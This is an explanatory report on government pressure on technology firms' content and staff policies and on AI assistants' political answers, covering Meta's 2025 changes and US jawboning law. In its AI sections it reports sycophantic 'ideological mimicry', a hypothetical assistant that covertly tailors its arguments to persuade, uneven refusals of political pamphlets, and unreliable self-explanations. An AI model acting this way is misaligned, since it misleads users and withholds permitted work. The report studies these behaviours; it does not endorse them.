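# Government pressure on technology firms' content policies, and AI assistants that fit their answers to political beliefs

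## How governments can reach a technology firm's policies and an AI assistant's answers

Governments can influence what technology companies let people post, how those companies treat their own staff, and what their AI products say about politics. In July 2025, for example, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, objected to how several chatbots answered the request "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Donald Trump last. Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to demand internal records and warned that the answers might break the state's consumer-protection law, according to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Some of the demands on these firms conflict. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*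 discussed Bailey's letters alongside a congressional effort against supposed bias on technology platforms, and remarked that Bailey was in effect complaining of too little censorship.

This section covers whether companies change their policies to suit a government, and whether a company, or a government pressing it, could set an AI assistant to frame political issues in a favoured way. "Policies" here includes content policies, which are the rules on what users may post or what an AI system may say, and staff policies such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, which aim to widen who gets hired, promoted or served. Framing an issue means choosing which facts to include, their order and emphasis, and the words used to present them.

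*How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) cites a survey in which about one in five US voters had asked chatbots about elections and politics. Many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide, so a law in one country can affect what voters in another read.

### How an assistant produces an answer

A large language model (a model) is a system trained on text to produce text. An assistant such as ChatGPT is the product people talk to, and it has other layers besides the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement among them. Anyone who wants to change an assistant's answers can therefore target the model or another layer, and different people control them.

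The developer first collects an enormous amount of text and trains the model to predict it piece by piece. The developer decides which text to include, but other people wrote it, and it contains their assumptions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* links the left-leaning answers of mainstream chatbots to training text from Reddit and Wikipedia.

The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. *The Hidden Bias* (2025), a study of political stereotypes in models, treats this step as a major source of political bias, in addition to the raw text. The developer chooses the raters and writes their instructions, so it has much finer control over this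 step than over the contents of the internet.

Once the model is in use, the company can steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's first message. Rewriting the prompt requires no retraining, so the company can change a political answer quickly and at low cost. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, ranks instructions by source. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. OpenAI's own system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (here meaning customers who build products on OpenAI's models), the user's requests, and finally "guidelines", which are defaults that even hints in the conversation can override. Users may not know that any system or developer message exists. Someone using a newspaper's or ministry's chatbot may be talking to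 OpenAI's model under a developer's instructions that they cannot read.

Many assistants also use retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. Whoever runs the search chooses which sites to include, and publishers decide what is on them. Under OpenAI's rules, a web page has no authority to instruct the model, but the model still uses the page's facts and wording in its answer. However, controlling the sources does not guarantee control of the answers. Brookings found that Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning, but still scored left of centre on two political quizzes.

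Filters are separate checks on the user's request or the model's draft. The operator sets them, and when one triggers, the user may get a refusal, which is a reply that declines all or part of the request. Stored user data consists of past conversations, saved memories and custom instructions. The model receives this data along with the system prompt before it writes. The user supplies most of the data, but the company decides what to keep and what to pass to the model.

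The US government works from a similar list. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, told federal agencies that they may ask sellers of models about training, system prompts, filters and any changes made by a reseller. They may also ask what a seller has altered to comply with another government's regulations, a sign that the US government is itself worried about foreign influence at these points.

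OpenAI has made promises about some of these routes. It says that in ChatGPT it will never intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity, and that neither personalisation nor adaptation to a country will override any rule above the guideline level. The promise about adaptation has an exception for legal compliance, so it may not apply when a government imposes a legal requirement. OpenAI encourages its business customers to keep to these principles but does not require it. The rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match them, partly because training can teach things nobody meant to teach.

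### The routes from a government office

The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society organizations, sorts government interventions into five types: binding law, non-binding standards, investment, procurement, and informal influence. For this subject, four categories are easier to use: formal orders, threats, rewards or contracts, and control of the text used to train models.

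A formal order rests on a statute, a regulation or a court ruling. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* cites China as the clearest example. China requires training data to embody "core socialist values" and developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model. Most orders are harder to spot. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined 12 countries and regions and found that governments often control what models say through existing rules, such as laws on national security or anti-state propaganda, which a review of new AI statutes alone would miss.

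Officials can informally press a private firm to change speech it carries or produces without issuing an order, a practice called jawboning. When this works, it is because the officials could later harm the firm, for example by opening an investigation, backing a hostile bill or holding up a merger. US constitutional law forbids officials to coerce firms into suppressing speech but allows them to argue and persuade, and the line between coercion and persuasion is hard to draw.

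Informal influence can be benign. The Global Network Initiative also classifies as informal influence the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, and the British government's agreement with developers to test models before launch. Someone who approves of those but objects to Bailey's letters, or the reverse, needs a reason other than the absence of a formal order. The content of the request and the consequences for a firm that refuses both matter.

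The government acts as a customer or an investor when it offers a contract or a reward. It can make payment depend on how a model behaves, as the Vought memorandum does for models that federal agencies buy. A contract looks milder than a threat because a firm can decline it, but the government is a very large customer. If maintaining two versions of a model costs much more than maintaining one, a firm could end up applying terms written for civil servants to the product that everyone uses.

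A government can also influence answers without contacting the company. If the government runs the main news outlets or punishes people who publish criticism, the text available in that country's language will lean in its favor, and developers anywhere may collect that text for training or retrieval. This method is slow and imprecise, but it leaves no letter or clause behind, and a developer could sincerely deny being pressured.

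A government can use an order, a threat or a contract to influence a firm's rules for users' posts, its DEI programmes or its assistant. Control of source text can change an assistant's answers but gives no direct control over whom the firm hires. A company that rewrites its posting rules usually publishes the new version, and employees notice when a staff programme closes. Changes to an assistant's answers are harder for outsiders to see, because the answers vary from one attempt to the next and reach people one at a time, in private.

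### The same slant for everyone, or an answer fitted to each person

People tend to use "biased AI" for two problems with different causes. One is political slant, where an assistant consistently tends to favour one side and gives everyone much the same slanted answer. The other is tailored answers, whose political content changes with what the assistant has been told or infers about the user's beliefs.

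A test for slant can miss tailoring completely. On a scale from 1 (strongly conservative) to 5 (strongly liberal), an assistant that gives liberals a 4 and conservatives a 2 averages 3 if it has equal numbers of each, and a tester with a blank account may well get a 3 too. The assistant looks neutral even though hardly any of its users has had a neutral answer. Brookings switched off the memory feature, where there was one, before running its quizzes, which is sensible for measuring slant but removes one of the main ways tailoring would happen.

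An AI assistant can fit its answers to a user's political beliefs without government pressure, and possibly without anyone intending it. Models are prone to sycophancy, which means saying what the user seems to want to hear. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia for what they call ideological mimicry, a shift in the model's stated position towards the one that the user's side of the conversation conveys. When they changed only the loaded words in a question, for instance "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", the model switched sides in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. The models also moved in the liberal direction when a short biography called the user liberal, and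 in the conservative direction when it called the user conservative.

The experiment does not show why the effect occurs. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that the model may learn political associations of words from its training text, and that training on human preferences may reward agreement. A one-line biography is a cruder signal than months of stored conversation, so the effect could be smaller or larger in everyday use.

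This kind of drift is a fault under OpenAI's published rules. A model may adapt its tone and style to a user without being asked, but its truthfulness and objectivity should change only on an explicit instruction. A company could still have a commercial reason not to fix the drift, because people tend to prefer models that agree with them.

Mimicry is less obviously attractive to a government, because moving the answer towards what the user already believes is of little use to an official who wants to change minds. An assistant that kept the conclusion fixed and fitted the argument to the listener would be more useful. Asked about a new border law, it might stress public order to one person and fairness to legal migrants to another, and persuade both to support the law. It would need an instruction, placed in fine-tuning or the system prompt, and stored data about the user. This use is hypothetical,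 but today's assistants already have the necessary parts. It would also be hard to police, since an attorney general who tested the assistant would see only the answer fitted to their own profile.

### Evidence of pressure, of compliance and of effect

People often infer from an official's demand that the company complied, and from the company's compliance that the assistant's answers changed. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

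Evidence of government pressure comes from letters, orders, contract clauses, emails and testimony that show what officials asked for and what they offered or threatened. Such records are scarce for chatbots. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise on content decisions, sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had sought data from AI companies or tried to change what models produce. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that none supplied the information. The replies varied, although Asare-Kyei, a member of the Board, describes the requests as declined. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of what the Board wanted. Many other agencies answered that they had no such information or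 no relevant policy, which is also what an agency would say if it had never contacted an AI company. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports count government requests for user data but include almost nothing on the substance of the companies' dealings with officials.

Compliance means that the firm changed something because of the pressure. Timing alone is weak evidence, since the firm may have been planning the change anyway, or may have wanted it and welcomed the excuse. Internal messages or a dated revision of a system prompt that matches a specific demand would be much better evidence. The free-speech group FIRE notes that no lawsuit followed Bailey's letter about ChatGPT's ranking, but writes that the threat "no doubt put considerable pressure on the company to revise its outputs". FIRE may be right about the pressure, but this doesn't establish whether OpenAI revised anything.

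To show that government pressure changed an assistant's answers, researchers have to ask the same questions in the same wording before and after the pressure, enough times to average out chance. It helps to include a model whose maker faced no such pressure. Brookings came fairly close to this when it gave seven chatbots political quizzes and compared the results with those of a 2024 study that had used identical prompts. It found no meaningful rightward move among mainstream assistants after the change of administration in Washington. The exception was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had publicly complained about one of Grok's answers and promised to fix it, so xAI may well have changed the answers on purpose without any official asking it to.

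An assistant's answers can also differ between governments for no known reason. Anthropic's Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one criticising the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia and China, according to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). The finding comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which calls the causes unclear. The pattern could come from caution learned in fine-tuning, a filter, or training text from countries where few people dare to publish criticism. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their own answers sound confident but are not a reliable account of what produced them, so asking the assistant will not settle the question.

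## What companies changed after the 2024 US election, and why

Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November 2024. Over roughly the next three months, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI changed rules or staff programmes of a kind Republicans had attacked. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, went furthest and made most of its changes in a single week.

### Meta in January 2025

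On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced new content policies in a video. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) presented them as a return to the company's roots in free expression and complained that "governments and legacy media have pushed to censor more and more."

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. It had been paying outside organisations to check viral posts, and when they rated a post false, Meta showed it to fewer people. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system it copied from Elon Musk's network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm publishes a note only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

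Meta also rewrote its rules on hate speech and renamed them the Hateful Conduct policy. Ortutay (2025) describes the main edits in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*. In a new clause, Meta permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", citing political and religious debate as the justification. It deleted a sentence saying that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may in some cases promote violence offline, but kept its bans on Holocaust denial and blackface. The internal guidance was blunter than the public text. According to Vanian, in *Why Meta had to ‘bend the knee to Trump’*, the news site The Intercept obtained examples of posts that moderators should now leave up, including "Migrants are no better than vomit."

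Meta's change to enforcement attracted less attention and may have mattered more. Its automatic filters used to scan for any breach of the rules, but would now look only for illegal and severe material such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta would act on lesser breaches only after a user reported them. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) reports that Meta would also recommend political content again and move moderation teams from California to Texas to counter a perception of liberal bias, although it already had moderators in Texas.

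On 10 January Meta told employees in a memo that it was closing several DEI programmes. It dropped its programme for buying from diverse suppliers and its "diverse slate" practice, which required managers to consider candidates from under-represented groups for open jobs. Meta promised fair and consistent hiring practices for everyone instead.

Some commentators with no stake in pleasing Trump liked Meta's new content rules. FIRE pointed out that they closely matched recommendations it had published in 2024. Inserra (2025), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, praised them in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, backed moves towards freer expression whatever the political motive, and noted that Meta's filters had wrongly suppressed LGBTQ+ content (EFF 2025). It hoped that Meta would relax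 its rules evenly, and not only on contested American topics.

The critics included many of Meta's own employees. One former employee, with Facebook's role in the violence against Myanmar's Rohingya minority in mind, told Platformer that the changes were "a precursor for genocide". Zuckerberg had accused the fact-checkers of political bias. Alexios Mantzarlis, who founded the International Fact-Checking Network, replied that they flagged the right more often because the right shared more misinformation. Both men could be partly correct, since the right may share more misinformation and fact-checkers may still choose topics unevenly.

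### Amazon, Google and OpenAI

Amazon began cutting back its diversity programs before Meta did, though the public learned of it later. In a December 2024 memo, Amazon executive Candi Castleberry told staff that the company was "winding down outdated programs and materials" on representation and inclusion. Amazon also replaced the separate commitments on equity for Black people and on LGBTQ+ rights on its public policy page with a shorter general statement about inclusion.

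Google followed in early February 2025, telling employees that it would stop setting hiring targets for under-represented groups. In 2020 it had set a target of raising the share of its leaders from these groups by 30% within five years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had stated in its annual reports for several years that it was "committed to making diversity, equity, and inclusion part of everything we do", but omitted this from the report it filed that month. In its email to staff, Google explained that, as a federal contractor, it was reviewing its programmes in light of recent court decisions and presidential orders.

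OpenAI changed its rules for what its assistant may say. The first edition of its Model Spec, from May 2024, told the assistant to take an objective point of view, encourage fairness and kindness, discourage hate, and not try to change anyone's mind. The February 2025 edition kept the objective point of view, added that no topic is off limits, and moved the advice against changing minds under a new heading, "Seek the truth together". OpenAI said the edition embraced "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to use AI to explore and debate controversial subjects without arbitrary restrictions. It denied that it was trying to please the new administration and said the change reflected its long-held belief in giving users more control.

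### Five explanations

Commentators have offered at least five explanations for these changes. More than one could be true, but they lead to different predictions about which firms would act, when, and what would happen inside them.

| Explanation | Timing | Inside the firm | Which firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Once a threat becomes credible | Executives estimate what officials could do to them | Those that officials have threatened |
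| Hope of favour | When new officials arrive | Executives court officials and brief them early | Those that want something particular from government |
| Leaders' convictions | Before an election as readily as after it | Leaders have argued for the change even when it cost them | Those whose leaders hold the views |
| Legal risk | After a ruling or an order | Lawyers lead, and only exposed programmes change | Federal contractors first |
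| Competitors or public opinion | After rivals have moved safely, or opinion has shifted | Executives study rivals, users and staff | Those competing for the same people |

Meta is the best-documented case. Vanian's sources said that a small group of executives drew up the content changes after the election, and that by New Year's Day the leadership was planning the announcement. Many employees and fact-checking partners did not know about the plans. Platformer cites a New York Times report that Meta executives told Trump's officials in advance, while the fact-checkers heard on the morning of the announcement. The timing and the advance notice weaken the view that Zuckerberg simply acted on principle, because someone with a settled belief about speech would not need to wait for the election result and would have no obvious reason to brief one party's officials first.

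There is also solid evidence that fear was a motive. In July 2024 Trump wrote that he would send "election fraudsters" to prison and warned "Zuckerbucks", referring to the $419.5 million that Zuckerberg and his wife gave in 2020 to help run elections. In a book published before the vote, Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal again. According to an anonymous source quoted by Vanian, Meta's security staff took this seriously enough to analyse how Trump could use the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies against Zuckerberg, and what Zuckerberg's defence would cost. Brendan Carr, the incoming chairman of the US communications regulator, had also sent Zuckerberg veiled threats about fact-checking.

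When reporters asked Trump whether his threats had led to the changes, he answered "probably". This often-cited answer is weak evidence, because Trump was not part of Meta's internal discussions and he likes to take credit. The security analysis is much stronger evidence, because it shows that people inside the company were taking the threat into account.

Meta wanted the White House to support its data centre construction and to regulate AI more lightly than the European Union does. In the video, Zuckerberg openly proposed working with Trump against foreign governments that press American companies to censor. Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, put Trump's friend Dana White on its board, and promoted Joel Kaplan, a Republican, to run its global policy. Meta may also have hoped that the administration would drop the federal antitrust case against it, but the government took the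 case to trial in April 2025, and Meta won in court that November.

It is nearly impossible to tell whether companies acted from fear of punishment or hope of favours. For a company that is already a defendant, leniency is both a favour and the absence of a punishment, and the same donation or policy change might secure either. The distinction matters less for predicting what a firm will do than for judging the officials, since threatening a firm is worse than accepting its flattery.

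Zuckerberg's convictions deserve more credit as a reason for Meta's changes than many critics gave them. He had defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University in 2019. In August 2024, before the election, he wrote to a congressional committee that he regretted not having resisted the Biden administration's pressure over Covid-19 posts. Platformer, which is hostile to the changes, acknowledges that Meta had been reducing its investment in fact-checking for a couple of years. Meta also laid off about 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023, including much of the staff who worked on election integrity and safety, and Vanian's sources said that Zuckerberg met less resistance inside the company afterwards.

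Zuckerberg may well have wanted to loosen Meta's content rules for some time. But his August letter came a month after Trump's threat, so it was less independent of political pressure than it looks. Zuckerberg named the "recent elections" as a catalyst, and the new wording followed the winning side's complaints quite closely. Meta had also received years of complaints from the left for deleting posts that supported Palestinians, as a company spokesman reminded Platformer, yet the permissions it added to its hate-speech rules concerned immigration and gender. Zuckerberg's convictions may explain why he was willing to make the changes, but the election better explains their timing and the choice of topics.

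Legal risk can explain only some of the changes. No court or statute required Meta to stop paying fact-checkers or to permit insults to migrants. The legal risk was clearer for DEI programmes. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, and employers' lawyers worried that hiring schemes would come next. On 21 January 2025 Trump signed an order that requires federal contractors to certify that they run no DEI programmes in breach of anti-discrimination law, with heavy financial liability for a false certificate. Google acted two weeks later and mentioned such orders, which fits the legal explanation. Amazon and Meta had acted before the order. They probably expected the new administration to read existing law differently, since it is hard to explain why companies responding to the 2023 ruling would both wait about eighteen months and then move within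 weeks of each other. If so, legal risk and government pressure are not really competing explanations, because the government was the source of the risk.

Imitation certainly played some part. Meta took Community Notes from X, which had loosened its own rules after Musk bought it in 2022 and had survived. Companies had also begun making similar changes before the election. In June 2023, YouTube, which Google owns, stopped removing false claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Google and Meta both trimmed DEI staff that year. Ford, Harley-Davidson and the retailer Lowe's cut back DEI in the summer of 2024 under pressure from conservative activists, before anyone knew who would win.

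Katie Harbath, a former policy director at Facebook, told Vanian that Meta typically "recalibrates" after major US elections, adjusting its policies to suit its business and reputation. She added, "In 2028, they'll recalibrate again." The company built up moderation and fact-checking after 2016, took a harder line on Covid-19 misinformation after 2020, and relaxed its policies after 2024. Meta seems to respond to whoever can hurt it most, and in 2016 that was not yet the president. After Trump won that year, Meta tightened controls that his supporters came to resent, because the anger at that time came from people who blamed Facebook for Russian interference and false stories.

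Among companies more broadly, the retreat seems to have been common but far from automatic. In March 2025 The New York Times found that the number of S&P 500 companies using the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" in their annual reports had fallen by more than half in a year, but many firms kept similar programmes under other names. Donations were also widespread. Amazon and Google each gave $1 million to the 2025 inauguration, up from about $58,000 and $285,000 respectively in 2017. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tim Cook of Apple each gave $1 million personally.

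Apple was an exception, though it had a great deal to lose from Trump's tariffs and its chief executive, Tim Cook, paid into the fund like the others. When a conservative group asked shareholders in February 2025 to make Apple abandon DEI, the board opposed the proposal and about 97% of votes went against it. Cook warned, however, that Apple might have to adjust if the law changed. Shareholders of the retailer Costco had rejected a similar proposal by an even wider margin a month earlier. Apple's example suggests that a firm could seek Washington's goodwill without giving up its staff policies, at least for a while, which counts against any claim that Amazon, Google or Meta had no choice.

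OpenAI's reasons are the hardest to determine. The timing of its changes fits the political explanations, and it had much to gain from the administration's favour, since Altman had stood beside Trump at the White House in January to announce an enormous data-centre project. The federal contract terms on political neutrality for AI suppliers came later, so OpenAI was not complying with those. But users had been complaining about preachy refusals since ChatGPT's launch, and a competitor, Musk's Grok, advertised itself as less restricted. Without internal records like those leaked from Meta, the evidence doesn't show which of these reasons led to the changes.

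The explanation that best fits Meta's changes is that Zuckerberg already favored them, layoffs had removed many of the people who would have objected, and the election led him to act by changing what the government might do to the company or for it. The legal explanation accounts for most of Google's change to its hiring targets. Amazon falls somewhere between the two, with less evidence either way.

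### Meta's own measurements since

Zuckerberg's main practical argument was that the filters made too many mistakes. In January 2025 Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be wrong. Meta later reported cutting US enforcement mistakes by about half in the first quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75%. Meta then began to publish "precision", the share of its removals that were correct.

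Meta also publishes prevalence, an estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules. Prevalence changed most for violent and graphic content on Facebook. The figures below come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

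| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Share of removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | 80–90% (Kaplan's estimate) |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 0.09% | no figure |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | steady, apart from a brief bug |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram |

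By these figures, such content became about three times as common in eighteen months, from a very low base. Meta attributed the early rise partly to its own effort to make fewer mistakes, the jump in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in how reviewers label samples, and the latest rise to world events. It has also started using AI to measure prevalence, so the 2026 figures may not be comparable with the older ones. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and again in the third quarter. Meta reports little change in most other categories, including hateful conduct.

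That last finding is not very reassuring, because prevalence counts only posts that break the current rules. A post calling gay people mentally ill broke the rules in December 2024 but not a month later, so a large increase in such posts would not raise the official prevalence of hateful conduct. The count of removals has a similar weakness. In the first quarter of 2025 Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget. This could mean that people posted less hate, but Meta had also cut back its searches for such content and stopped classifying some of it as hate.

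Precision has a different problem, because a company can raise it by removing fewer posts. Suppose a filter removes 80 posts that clearly break the rules and 20 doubtful ones, of which 10 turn out to be innocent. Its precision is 90%. If the company now leaves all doubtful posts alone, precision rises to 100%. This is a real gain for the people whose 10 innocent posts stay up, but precision doesn't count the 10 rule-breaking posts that also stay up. By this measure, Meta has improved only modestly, from the 80–90% implied by Kaplan's estimate to about 91%. The number of US mistakes has fallen much more, probably in large part because Meta makes fewer removals.

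### What outsiders have counted

The largest outside study comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit that has long criticised Meta. CCDH collected nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, 50 from each party, in the six months before and the six months after the changes. ASIS International (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) notes that threats against members of both parties increased, as did comments inciting violence against Trump.

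An AI classifier sorted the comments with about 79% accuracy, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Errors at that rate make the absolute counts uncertain, but they are unlikely to produce a fourfold rise by themselves. The cause is harder to establish. Meta had begun to show people more politics in the same months, and more comments of every kind would include more abusive ones, as the researchers note. However, the "before" period included the presidential campaign, when one would expect abuse of politicians to be at its worst. The study did not compare Facebook with a platform that kept its old rules. It supports the claim that members of Congress faced far more visible abuse on Facebook after the change, and it makes Meta's decisions a likely cause, but it does not separate the effect of the rewritten rules from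 that of the reduced filtering.

Two other findings support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found that antisemitic comments aimed at the 30 Jewish members of Congress rose by 500%, from an average of 6.5 a day, according to JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy*. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* reports that three advocacy organizations surveyed 7,000 users from groups that Meta's rules are meant to protect, and most said they felt less safe. However, people who answer a survey from a campaign group may not be typical.

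### Community Notes against fact-checks

Meta's Community Notes started slowly. In September 2025 the program had about 70,000 contributors, who had written 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published only about 6%, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. That is roughly 900 notes for the entire United States. A year later Meta announced more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July 2026.

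Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compared the 50,000 with Meta's own figures for the European Union, where fact-checking continues. Meta applied fact-check labels to about 49 million pieces of content there in 2025. Most of the gap arises because Meta's software immediately finds and labels duplicates once a checker has rated a claim false, whereas each copy of a post needs its own note and round of voting. A "false" rating also reduced a post's reach, which a note does not do.

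Meta replies that it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the old American programme. This is hard to reconcile with the European numbers, because 50,000 notes over about a year and a half is roughly a hundred a day, while the European labels come to about 135,000 a day. Meta may be comparing notes with original fact-checks and leaving out the automatic labels on copies.

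Meta's notes may also appear on different posts from the ones fact-checkers covered. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked for notes on Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% for X's version. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. The voting rule probably contributes. A note on a polarising claim needs approval from people who disagree about that claim, so committed partisans can block an accurate note. The rule also protects users from one-sided corrections, which was Zuckerberg's complaint about the fact-checkers, so it is hard to stop partisans blocking notes without losing that protection.

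### The Oversight Board's objections

The Oversight Board congratulated Meta in January 2025, in a message that Platformer called "disturbingly obsequious". By April it was more critical, objecting in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing about any prior study of their effect on human rights. It issued 17 recommendations. PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reports that the Board also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy, arguing that rules need neutral wording. In the same batch of decisions, however, a majority of the Board agreed with Meta that two posts attacking transgender people's access to bathrooms and sports should stay up.

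Meta answered that it had assessed the risks before 7 January and had considered safeguards such as user reports, but it has not published the assessment. In its case page *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), updated in June 2025, Meta rejected one of the Board's proposals outright. Meta's moderators allow an attack on a group if it might refer to fewer than half of the group's members. The Board wanted the opposite presumption, and Meta replied that this would restrict legitimate speech.

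In March 2026, the Oversight Board published *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, which reviewed Meta's plan to introduce the programme outside the US. The Board expressed "serious doubts" that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, given the delays and the small number published. It advised Meta to keep the programme out of countries with repressive governments, ongoing conflicts or organised disinformation networks. It could not judge how notes had worked in the US because Meta had supplied only confidential summary figures.

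### Late 2026

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Latin American countries, including Venezuela and Nicaragua. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* reports that no notes are public during the test and fact-checkers there continue to work, but that Meta has suggested their role could end. The Oversight Board (2026) replied that some of these countries have the risk factors it had listed, that it was still waiting for Meta's criteria, and that notes should not directly replace fact-checking. Meta had already renewed its fact-checking contracts outside the US for 2026, but with less money.

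In the United States, Democrats now put pressure on technology firms too. In a December 2025 *Letter to Meta*, the Democratic senators Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich (2025) blamed the January changes for a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic behaviour on Meta's platforms and reminded the company of assurances it had given Congress. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats complained of censorship, as Republicans had done earlier. Demand Progress' *Investigate and break up Meta*, a petition from a progressive campaign group, lists a Democratic Senate candidate's suspended Instagram account and another candidate's interrupted advertisements. A few such cases do not establish bias, because by Meta's own count about one in eleven removals on Facebook is wrong, and some of those mistakes will affect candidates by chance.

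The Democrats' victory in the midterms offers an early test of Harbath's prediction. Kaplan, the Republican whom Meta had promoted just before Trump's inauguration, announced his departure in October 2026, when forecasts already pointed to a Democratic victory (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*). The timing is consistent with Meta preparing for a change of power in Congress, but executives leave for many reasons, and Meta has not reversed its January 2025 content rules. Trump also remains president until January 2029, so the officials who could most directly punish or reward Meta have not changed.

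## Threats to make firms remove content, and the legal limit on them

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to suppress lawful speech, but it does not bind private companies, so Meta may delete almost any post. An official who has no legal power to remove a post can therefore try to get Meta to remove it.

In a typical case of jawboning, an official objects to something a company carries. The company's executives know that the official, or someone else in the same government, has the power to hurt the company. One post or app is worth almost nothing to a large company compared with that risk, so they take it down, normally citing the company's own rules. The person who wrote the post cares about it far more than the company does, but gets only a notice from the company and may never learn that an official was involved. Because no official issued an order, there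 is nothing to appeal, and no judge considers whether the speech was lawful.

Ordinary police work can look much like government coercion from the outside. When a detective tells Facebook about a death threat and Facebook deletes it, an official with police power has objected to a post and the company has complied. Courts therefore need a test to distinguish the two.

### Persuasion and coercion

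The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island had unconstitutionally censored paperback books by putting pressure on their distributors. In the 1950s the state set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One wholesaler stopped taking orders for the listed books and pulled copies from shops. The Court considered this censorship even without a ban, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them.

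The Court restated the rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated banks and insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association alleged that she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker as harshly as they like and urge companies to cut ties, but they may not say or do anything that a reasonable listener would take, in context, as a threat to use government power against companies that refuse to help silence or punish the speaker.

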